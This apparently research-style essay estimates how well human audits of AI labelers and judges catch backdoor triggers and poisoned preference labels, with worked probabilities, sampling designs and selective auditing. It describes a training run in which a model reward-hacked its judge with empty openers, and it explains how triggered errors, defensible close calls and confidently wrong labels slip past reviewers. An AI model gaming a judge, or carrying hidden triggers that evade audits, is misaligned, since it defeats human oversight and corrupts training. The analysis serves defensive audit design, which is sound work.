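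The number of altered items may matter more than their share of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters to produce gibberish after a trigger. About 250 altered documents were enough at every size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Training with 100 altered documents was not enough. In a later stage of training, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference.

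If the same were true of preference labels, enlarging a dataset would make the wrong labels harder for reviewers to find but no less harmful. But Souly and colleagues did not test judges or preference data, and some evidence suggests their result may not extend to them. When Rando and Tramèr altered 3% of the data and trained on it twice, the trigger worked less well than when they altered 5% and trained on it once, even though the model saw more altered prompts in total. They concluded that in reinforcement learning the share of altered prompts may matter more than the number.

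### A trigger that nobody planted

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trigger that arose by accident. The researchers were training a model with a judge that compared the model's answers with reference solutions. The training run collapsed, and the model began to write only openers such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step," which the judge marked correct.

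The judge, a 2024 model called Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, agreed well with people on 500 ordinary answers, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But it accepted an average of 66.8% of empty answers across ten openers or punctuation marks and five sets of problems. GPT-4o agreed with people slightly better and still accepted 14.6%. Retraining smaller judges with 20,000 openers marked as wrong reduced their acceptance rate to less than 1%.

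Any reviewer who saw the answer "Solution" labeled "correct" would have rejected the label. But ordinary answers rarely look like this, so a sample of them would rarely include one. Then the model in training learned to give empty answers because they earned a reward, and these answers went from almost absent to dominating the data. An audit at the start of training can therefore underestimate how common a trigger in the answers will be, because training can make it more common. The researchers discovered the problem because the whole run had collapsed, with answers falling to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words).

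### Triggers a reader can see

Suppose the trigger is an odd phrase at the start of a prompt. A reviewer looking at one item can see the phrase and tell that the label is wrong, but nothing on the screen shows that the two are connected. Real prompts contain typos, pasted fragments and stray code, and the reviewer's job is to judge the label, so most reviewers would correct the label without mentioning the phrase.

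If the trigger is a topic, a polite tone or a company's name, the reviewer has no odd phrase to notice. In *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (You and Lowd, 2025), seven readers who knew what to look for missed 22% of altered texts when the alteration was conspicuous and 45% to 76% when it resembled ordinary wording. Half of the texts were altered, so people who rarely see triggers and aren't looking for them would probably miss more.

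A reviewer doesn't have to notice the trigger to catch the error. Someone who knows that Lima is the capital of Peru will reject "Quito" whatever comes before the question. A visible trigger mainly helps afterwards, when someone looks for what the rejected labels have in common.

### Choices that anyone could defend

Reviewers can prove some labels wrong from a single item. For example, if the labeler prefers a summary that invents a refund policy, a reviewer can find the error by reading the original post. But the reviewer can't tell from that item alone whether the labeler made an ordinary mistake or would do the same for every post about that company.

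Plain errors also have a stronger effect on training. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) compared plainly mislabeled examples with altered examples whose labels were correct. The correctly labeled ones were less conspicuous, but it took at least 25 times as many to have the same effect. This helps reviewers, because corruption that avoids obvious errors has to affect many more items. However, the experiments used a different kind of training, and preference data also allows wrong labels on close calls, which fall between plain errors and correct labels.

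Ding and colleagues describe an example in which a user asked a technical question and wanted a short answer. The judge preferred the more complete of two answers under the original instructions, and a minimal answer with less information under the edited ones. A reviewer could defend either choice. But a model trained on labels from the edited instructions gave one-token answers even where a brief explanation would have been more useful. Reading the instructions might not have helped a reviewer catch the problem, since people who compared the two versions without knowing which was which tended to prefer the edited one.

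Labels on close calls can be biased as a group even when many of them contain no error individually. For example, a labeler might decide 200 close calls between summaries and choose the one that flatters the company 190 times. Each choice may be defensible, so a reviewer looking at one of them could notice at most that the decision was close.

### Scattered and bunched triggers

The same 100 wrong labels can look very different to reviewers depending on where they fall. If they are scattered evenly through 100,000 labels, a reviewer who checks 500 a day will see one every two days, along with about ten ordinary errors. The reviewer may well have forgotten one by the time the next appears.

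If all 100 errors fall in one batch of 1,000, whoever reviews that batch will see 50 a day and has a good chance of noticing the resemblance. The other reviewers will see none and will truthfully report that the labeler is doing well. The reviewer who sees the errors may still misread them. If the batch covers a single topic, they may look like an ordinary weakness in that topic. If they are close calls, the reviewer may start to treat the labeler's choices as the standard for that kind of post.

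Altered items can be just as effective in training when they are bunched together. Rando and Tramèr found that corrupting only comparisons about one topic, murder, lowered the share of altered data needed to affect the final model from 5% to 3%, although the effect was mostly limited to that topic. Souly and colleagues found that the spacing of altered items made little difference unless they were packed very densely. A team therefore can't assume that the most harmful arrangement is also the easiest to see. Each item looks the same on the screen in either arrangement, so a reviewer can learn about the arrangement only by remembering or looking up other items.

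### Why the evidence lies in the pattern

In the earlier example of 100,000 labels, the overall error rate was 1.1%, but it was 1% for inputs without the trigger and 100% for inputs with it. A reviewer can't see this difference by looking at a single label. They have to compare the two groups and know the right answer for enough of the items.

Suppose a reviewer starts with odds of 1 to 999 that a company's name is a trigger. An honest labeler gets 1% of posts that name the company plainly wrong, and a corrupted one gets all of them wrong, so by Bayes' rule each plain error multiplies the odds of a trigger by 100. One error raises the probability from 0.1% to 9%, and a second raises it to 91%.

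Close calls are much less informative. If an honest labeler favors the flattering summary half the time and a corrupted one does so 95% of the time, each such choice multiplies the odds of corruption by only 1.9. One choice raises the probability from 0.1% to 0.19%, ten in a row raise it to 38%, and about twenty raise it past 99%. These figures assume that honest errors are independent, but a labeler that misunderstands the company's products would also make several mistakes in a row, so the real evidence is weaker.

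The calculation also assumes that the reviewer already suspects the company's name. The trigger could instead be a post's length, topic, tone, date or any of hundreds of other features. An honest labeler has a 1 in 1,024 chance of favoring a given side in all ten close calls, so a reviewer who searched 1,000 features would expect about one to look suspicious by luck. The reviewer would then need fresh items with that feature to find out whether the pattern was real.

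Software can compare far more groups than a person can. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a detector that ranks groups of inputs by how suspicious they are. In all eight backdoored models, the group containing the trigger stood out clearly from harmless groups. One model's trigger was an expression of obsession with Harry Potter. Inputs that only mentioned Harry Potter, or that expressed obsession with another fictional series, also stood out, so the search didn't need to start with exactly the right group.

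People who see only the labels may not get such hints. Souly and colleagues tested phrases that resembled their triggers and found that the models usually behaved normally. A reviewer who suspected a phrase close to the real trigger could check dozens of items containing the suspected phrase and find every label correct.

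## What a human audit can be expected to catch

Suppose a labeler has produced 100,000 labels. It makes unintentional errors on 1% of ordinary inputs and mislabels every input that carries a trigger, and 100 inputs (0.1%) carry one. The team draws 2,000 labels at random, and one reviewer checks each. At a minute a label, this takes about 33 hours. The sample will contain about two triggered items, so whether the audit catches these errors depends on how many are drawn and whether reviewers flag them.

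### The chance of a catch

Let *t* be the share of items that carry the trigger and *h* the hit rate on them. A label drawn at random is both triggered and caught with probability *th*. The chance that *n* draws produce no catch is (1 − *th*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one catch is

1 − (1 − *th*)^*n* ≈ 1 − *e*^(−*nth*).

With perfect reviewers, *nth* is 2 and the audit has an 86% chance of catching at least one triggered item. About one audit in seven still fails because its sample contains no triggered items.

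One caught error looks like any other mistake, so a team would probably need several to suspect a pattern. The number of catches roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, with mean *m* = *nth*. The chance of three or more is

1 − *e*^(−*m*) (1 + *m* + *m*²/2).

A sample of *n* items gives a 95% chance of at least one catch when (1 − *th*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *th*), or about 3/(*th*). A 95% chance of at least three catches requires a sample of about 6.3/(*th*).

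| Hit rate | Expected catches in 2,000 labels | Chance of at least one | Chance of three or more | Sample for a 95% chance of one | Sample for a 95% chance of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 86% | 32% | 3,000 | 6,300 |
| 67% | 1.34 | 74% | 15% | 4,500 | 9,400 |
| 34% | 0.68 | 49% | 3% | 8,800 | 18,500 |

The two lower hit rates come from the experiment in *Near-Perfect Automation*. They are only illustrative, because monitoring search feeds is a different task from reading labels.

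*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) reports a hit rate from a task closer to label review, in which one person checked image labels without seeing any model's output. On items with known answers, this annotator caught 10 of 14 wrong labels (71%) and rejected no correct ones. That hit rate would give a 76% chance of catching at least one wrong label in 2,000 labels. But because the test included only 14 wrong labels, the annotator's true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 90%. The annotator also marked 28% of items as unclear.

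Veterinarians face the same problem when they test a sample of animals to show that a herd is free of disease. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* points out that absolute proof would require a perfect test on every animal, so a clean sample can only reduce suspicion. If a team initially sees a 10% chance that its labeler has this kind of corruption, an audit that catches no triggered error lowers that estimate to 1.5% with perfect reviewers, 2.8% at a 67% hit rate and 5.3% at 34%.

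### How a catch gets lost among others

Those figures assume someone would recognize a triggered error among all the labels the reviewers dispute. The sample of 2,000 contains about 20 honest errors and about 2 triggered ones. If reviewers also dispute 2% of the correct labels, they add about 40 false alarms.

| Hit rate | Triggered errors caught | Honest errors caught | False alarms | Triggered share of all disputes |
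|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 20 | 40 | 3.2% |
| 67% | 1.3 | 13.4 | 40 | 2.5% |
| 34% | 0.7 | 6.8 | 40 | 1.4% |

The total number of disputes reveals almost nothing. *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection by combining transmission model predictions with disease surveys* gives the formula for the chance that an imperfect test comes back positive. With prevalence *p*, hit rate *h* and false-alarm rate *f*, the chance that a reviewer disputes a random label is

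*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*.

At a 67% hit rate, reviewers would dispute about 54 labels from the corrupted labeler and 53 from an otherwise identical one without the corruption. The total typically varies by about seven in either direction by chance. To tell the two labelers apart by counting disputes, a team would need about 240,000 labels, six times the 40,000 it would need if it knew every right answer.

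A second person can settle the disputes and remove the false alarms, which leaves about 15 confirmed errors at a 67% hit rate. On average, one in 11 of these is triggered. The team corrects all 15, including any triggered ones, and may reasonably conclude that the labeler is about as accurate as expected.

Three catches is a sensible minimum for a pattern because coincidences are common when a team looks at many features. If two sampled posts name a certain company and the labeler is honest, the chance that reviewers dispute both labels is about 1 in 1,400. But a team that examined 1,000 features, each present in two sampled posts, would expect 0.7 such coincidences. If each feature appeared in three posts, the team would expect only 0.02 features to have all three labels disputed.

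### Where the calculation could be wrong

The formula treats catches of triggered errors as independent. But triggered errors resemble one another, so reviewers who accept one may accept them all. In the extreme case, reviewers catch every error caused by 67% of triggers and none caused by the other 33%. The average hit rate is still 67%, but the chance of at least one catch falls from 74% to 58%, and even an unlimited sample couldn't raise it above 67%. The chance of three or more catches rises from 15% to 22%, because reviewers who can spot a trigger's errors catch every one in the sample. With an average hit rate of 34%, the chance of at least one catch falls from 49% to 29%, and the chance of three or more rises from 3% to 11%.

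Blatant errors are easier to catch than biased preferences. If the labeler marks an empty answer as correct, nearly every attentive reviewer will object, and the chance that the audit catches the problem approaches 86%. A labeler that always favors the summary that flatters a company may be right half the time, so the sample contains only one triggered error on average. The audit then has a 63% chance of catching the bias with perfect reviewers and a 29% chance at a 34% hit rate. If the wrong choices are close calls that reviewers reject one time in ten, the chance is about 10%.

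Catching one error might make a reviewer more suspicious and so help them catch later ones. In the *Near-Perfect Automation* experiment, trust fell among people who noticed a failure. But the effect may be brief. In *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), 40 people rode in a simulated self-driving car that twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds. They watched the road more as soon as the failure began, and less again as soon as it ended. Their trust fell at once but later recovered fully.

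Suspicion raised by a first catch could make a reviewer more likely to reach three catches, though it can't affect the chance of the first. If one person reviewed the whole sample, and catching one triggered item permanently raised their hit rate from 34% to 67%, the chance of three or more catches would rise from 3% to 9%. In practice, several people would probably share the audit. Triggered items would also be about 1,000 labels apart, or nearly 17 hours of work, so a reviewer whose suspicion lasts a few minutes would have relaxed long before the next one.

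Clustering doesn't change the expected number of triggered items in an audit if the team draws labels individually at random, but it matters a great deal if the team draws whole batches. Suppose the 100,000 labels come in 1,000 batches of 100, and all the triggered items fall in ten batches, with ten in each. An audit of 20 random batches still covers 2,000 labels, but it has only an 18% chance of including an affected batch. Reviewers who get such a batch will almost certainly catch at least one triggered item, even at a 34% hit rate. The overall chance of catching three or more is about 13%, compared with 3% if the team draws labels individually.

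Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives a general correction for samples like this. If a team takes *b* items from each batch, and ρ measures how alike items in the same batch are, the required sample grows by the factor

*D* = 1 + (*b* − 1)ρ.

In the example, ρ is about 0.1 and *D* is about 11, so the 2,000 labels provide about as much information as 185 independent ones.

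### Larger samples and second reviewers

The expected number of catches rises in proportion to the sample size. At a 34% hit rate, a 95% chance of at least one catch requires reviewing 8,800 labels. That would cost $8,800 at a dollar a label, which is small for a large training project, and take about 147 hours at a minute each. A team could split the work into short sessions to limit any decline in detection.

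Real audits can be smaller than this. *AgentDrift* (2026) describes a dataset of step-by-step records of AI agents, including agents that followed instructions planted by an attacker. Its creators read 1,200 records in full, 200 from each of six source categories, and found 99.6% of the labels correct. If 0.1% of the records had contained triggered errors, a random sample of this size would have had a 70% chance of including at least one. Reviewers who noticed 34% of the errors they saw would have had about a one-in-three chance of catching any.

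Inspection was much more effective against a large failure. An early version of the *AgentDrift* labeling rules was so loose that the labels on attacked records were right less than one time in ten. Inspection exposed this, and the creators rewrote the rules. An error that affects most items in a category is obvious after checking a few dozen of them, but one that affects 0.1% of a dataset may not appear in a sample of hundreds.

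A team could have two people check each label instead of checking more labels. If each reviewer catches an error with probability *h* and their misses are independent, at least one of them catches it with probability 1 − (1 − *h*)², which is 89% when *h* is 67% and 56% when *h* is 34%. But single reviewers could check twice as many labels with the same labor, which is better for catching triggered errors.

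| Audit | At least one catch, *h* = 67% | At least one catch, *h* = 34% | Three or more, *h* = 67% | Three or more, *h* = 34% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 labels, one reviewer each | 74% | 49% | 15% | 3% |
| 2,000 labels, two independent reviewers each | 83% | 68% | 26% | 11% |
| 4,000 labels, one reviewer each | 93% | 74% | 50% | 16% |

Two reviewers who each dispute 2% of correct labels also produce about 78 false alarms in 2,000 labels, compared with 40 for one reviewer. The team can avoid the extra false alarms by counting only labels that both reviewers dispute, but then the hit rate falls to 45% or 12%.

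Whether two people's misses are independent depends on the task. In the searches for rare targets that Chen and Howe cite, two people tended to miss the same targets, but in a more recent experiment their misses were close to independent. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), people searched simulated mammograms for the letter E, which appeared in 10% of the images. Those working alone found 40% of the targets. Others believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair but never saw their partner's marks. Together, the pairs found 71%, more than the 65% expected from two people working independently with the same hit rate as those who worked alone.

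Individually, the two members of the pairs found about 50% and 46% of the targets, slightly more than the solo inspectors. Two independent people with those rates would find 73%, so the pairs' misses overlapped only a little. This was probably because every target was visible once uncovered and was found by several participants. But two reviewers can both accept a plausible wrong label for the same reason.

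A second reviewer who can see the first one's verdict may put in less effort, and hiding that verdict is an easy precaution. In another experiment by Cymek, second inspectors saw accurate marks that they believed came from a partner. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors. When the marks stopped, they found about as many targets as people working alone. But Cymek cites a study of document checking, a task closer to label review, in which people spent less time and missed more errors after a highly reliable colleague had checked the document.

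A team can also estimate the hit rate from double review. If one reviewer finds 15 wrong labels and a second independently finds 10 of those 15, the second reviewer's hit rate is about 67%. The estimate is too high if both tend to miss the same errors. Inserting known errors gives another estimate, but only for the kinds of errors the team thought to insert.

### Judging without seeing the AI's answer

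Reviewers who label items before seeing the AI's choice can't defer to it, and the experiments on judging first suggest that this matters most for debatable labels. Labeling first should help reviewers catch a larger share of biased close calls, but it also creates many more disagreements. In the summary data described at the start, human raters agreed with one another about 75% of the time. If reviewers agreed with a sound labeler equally often, they would disagree with it on about 500 of 2,000 labels. One or two triggered errors would be even harder to find among those 500 than among 54 disputes.

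A team can reduce the number of disagreements by showing the reviewer the AI's answer afterward and asking whether it is defensible. It should still keep the reviewer's first judgments, because a consistent lean in the disagreements can reveal a bias that no single item proves. When two honest judges differ on close calls about a company, each should favor the company about half the time. If the labeler favors it in all ten disagreements, that is unlikely to be luck. A random sample of 2,000 labels would include only about two posts that name the company, so the team would have to sample those posts more heavily.

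### Sampling by topic or source

Suppose the data covers 20 topics of very different sizes, and the team checks 100 labels from each. If all the triggered items belong to a topic that makes up 1% of the data, and they are 10% of that topic, the audit will include about ten of them, compared with about two in a simple random sample of 2,000 labels. Even if reviewers catch only 34% of the triggered items they see, the chance of catching at least one rises from 49% to 97%, and the chance of catching three or more rises from 3% to 66%.

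Sampling equally from each topic helps only if the trigger belongs to a small topic. If the trigger is a phrase that appears equally often in every topic, the audit still includes about two triggered items. If it occurs only in a topic that makes up 20% of the data, equal sampling gives that topic just 5% of the checks. The expected number of triggered items then falls to 0.5, and the chance of catching any at a 34% hit rate falls to 16%. A team can avoid this loss by keeping its ordinary random sample and adding checks for small topics.

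Teams can also adjust the sample as results come in. In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026) studied 33,403 wildlife labels from Kenya, where errors clustered strongly by camera station. Their method predicts the error rate for each combination of label and station, then selects more items to check from groups that are large or uncertain. It estimated the overall error rate to within two percentage points after a median of 603 checks, compared with 4,021 for an earlier method with a similar guarantee.

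That precision doesn't help detect a 0.1% trigger, which is 20 times smaller than the margin of error. The method could even direct checks away from the trigger. When the goal is to estimate the error rate, the method gives a group with a predicted error rate *ê* checks in proportion to its size times √(*ê*(1 − *ê*)). A group with a predicted error rate of 1% therefore gets only a quarter as many checks per label as one with 20%. Lin and colleagues reserve some checks for sampling in proportion to group size, so no group is ignored entirely.

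Their method can also prioritize errors with larger consequences. In Kenya, labels feed into a biodiversity score that can determine payments to landowners, and a cow mislabeled as a lion raises the score more than a mix-up between two common species. Correcting the submitted labels lowered the score from 8.16 to 4.94. A labeling team could similarly prioritize errors that would all push a reward model in the same direction, if it knew which direction to worry about.

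Reviewers can also choose which labels to check by looking for those that other models disagree with. Guo found that 11.1% of the labels in the image dataset ImageNet were wrong, but that 61% were wrong among images where 66 classifiers all disagreed with the label. In another dataset, CIFAR-10, only 0.8% of labels were wrong, which is closer to the error rate of a good labeler. One of the strictest filters there selected 13 images, seven of which had wrong labels. The 10,000 test images had about 80 wrong labels in total, so that filter missed more than 90% of them.

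Other models can catch triggered errors if they don't share the corruption and can tell that the labels are wrong. Guo also tested two recent AI judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and counted a label as wrong only when both rejected it. On one set of images, they caught one of the 14 wrong labels that the human annotator had found. On other sets, they caught between 40% and 72% of errors, so a team would need to test such judges on its own data before relying on them.

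### Looking for what disputed labels have in common

Grouping the disputed labels can help a team recognize a pattern, but the team also needs to know how many undisputed posts share the same feature. Four disputed posts that name the same company would be alarming if no other posts named it, but they would match the ordinary dispute rate if 150 posts named it in total.

A team that suspects a particular feature can test it with little extra review. The full dataset in the example contains 100 posts that name the company, and reviewers can check 50 that they haven't seen. At a 34% hit rate, they would dispute about 17 if the name is a trigger and about one if it isn't. Identifying the right feature is harder, and takes several caught errors, a lucky guess or software that can search for it.

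Software can search for labels that differ from those of similar examples. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, tested this on an attack that changed 3% of the labels in an image dataset but none of the images. A model trained on the altered labels misclassified 99.7% of the test images that showed the kind of object the attacker chose and carried the trigger. To find the altered labels, their detector measured how many of each image's 20 nearest neighbors had a different label.

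The result depended on how the software measured similarity between images. When it used features from a model trained on the altered labels, it rated a wrong label as more suspicious than a correct one only 55% of the time, where chance would be 50%. When it used a public image model that had not been trained on those labels, it did so 97% of the time. A team that groups disputed labels should therefore avoid using a reward model trained on the same suspect data.

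The method also has limits for preference labels. Dey and Islam worked with images, involved no human reviewers and tested a higher rate of altered labels than 0.1%. On three of their four pairs of image classes, removing suspicious items left about a quarter of the attack's effect. Comparing neighbors works only if most of them have correct labels. If the trigger is a topic and the labeler is biased on every post about it, the nearest neighbors may all share the bias, and the biased label will seem to fit.

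### Selective auditing

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people check every label whose confidence score is below a threshold, plus a random share of the others. Without the random checks, reviewers would never find the mistakes the labeler made with high confidence.

The threshold changes as reviewers find errors. Let α be the share of errors the team is willing to leave unchecked, γ the spot-check rate and η a step size the team chooses. When reviewers find an error among the low-confidence labels, the threshold falls by ηα. When they find one in a spot check, it rises by η(1 − γ − α)/γ. With α at 10% and γ at 5%, the rise is 170 times as large as the fall, partly because one error in a 5% sample suggests about 20 among the confident labels.

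Gibbs and colleagues proved that the share of errors left unchecked differs from α by at most

(1/η + 1/γ) / *N*,

where *N* is the expected total number of errors. The share is the expected number of unchecked errors divided by *N*. The result needs no assumptions about the order of the data or the quality of the confidence scores. It holds even if an attacker chooses the scores, so corrupted confidence does not break the guarantee.

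But the guarantee covers all errors pooled together, so triggered errors can make up most of those left unchecked. The example has 1,100 errors, of which 100 are triggered. With α at 10%, the system can leave about 110 errors unchecked and still meet its target. If the labeler is highly confident on every triggered item, reviewers see those items only in spot checks, which find about five of the errors. The other 95 can then pass unchecked, along with 15 untriggered errors, without exceeding the limit.

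A stricter target of α = 5% would allow only 55 unchecked errors, fewer than the 95 triggered errors that spot checks would miss. The system would have to raise the threshold above even the highest confidence scores and check every item with at least 40% probability. The guarantee would still hold, but corrupted confidence would greatly increase the amount of checking the audit requires.

The guarantee is weaker when errors are rare. With η and γ both at 0.05, the maximum difference from α is 40/*N*, where *N* is the number of errors. The difference is at most 3.6 percentage points for 1,100 errors, but the bound exceeds 100% for a stream of 2,000 labels with 22 errors, so it sets no real limit. Applying the method separately to each topic would stop errors in one topic from using up another's allowance, but each topic would have fewer errors and a weaker guarantee. Gibbs and colleagues offer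 a version for rare errors that limits unchecked errors as a share of all labels. A limit of 0.5% would still allow every triggered error in the example to pass.

The proof also assumes that reviewers are always right. If they catch only 67% of the errors they check, and α is 10%, about 10% of all errors go unchecked and another 30% get past a reviewer. Errors that reviewers accept don't affect the threshold, so it can't adjust for a kind of error that every reviewer misses.

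In tests on screening harmful requests, annotating interviews and labeling text and images, the share of unchecked errors usually stayed close to the target, and the methods required less checking than random selection. Those tests measured ordinary errors. When a trigger causes errors on which the labeler is confident, only the spot checks can catch them, and these amount to a random audit. At a 5% rate, the spot checks cover about 5,000 of the 100,000 labels and include about five triggered items. With a 34% hit rate, reviewers have an 82% chance of catching at least one and a 24% chance of catching three or more.
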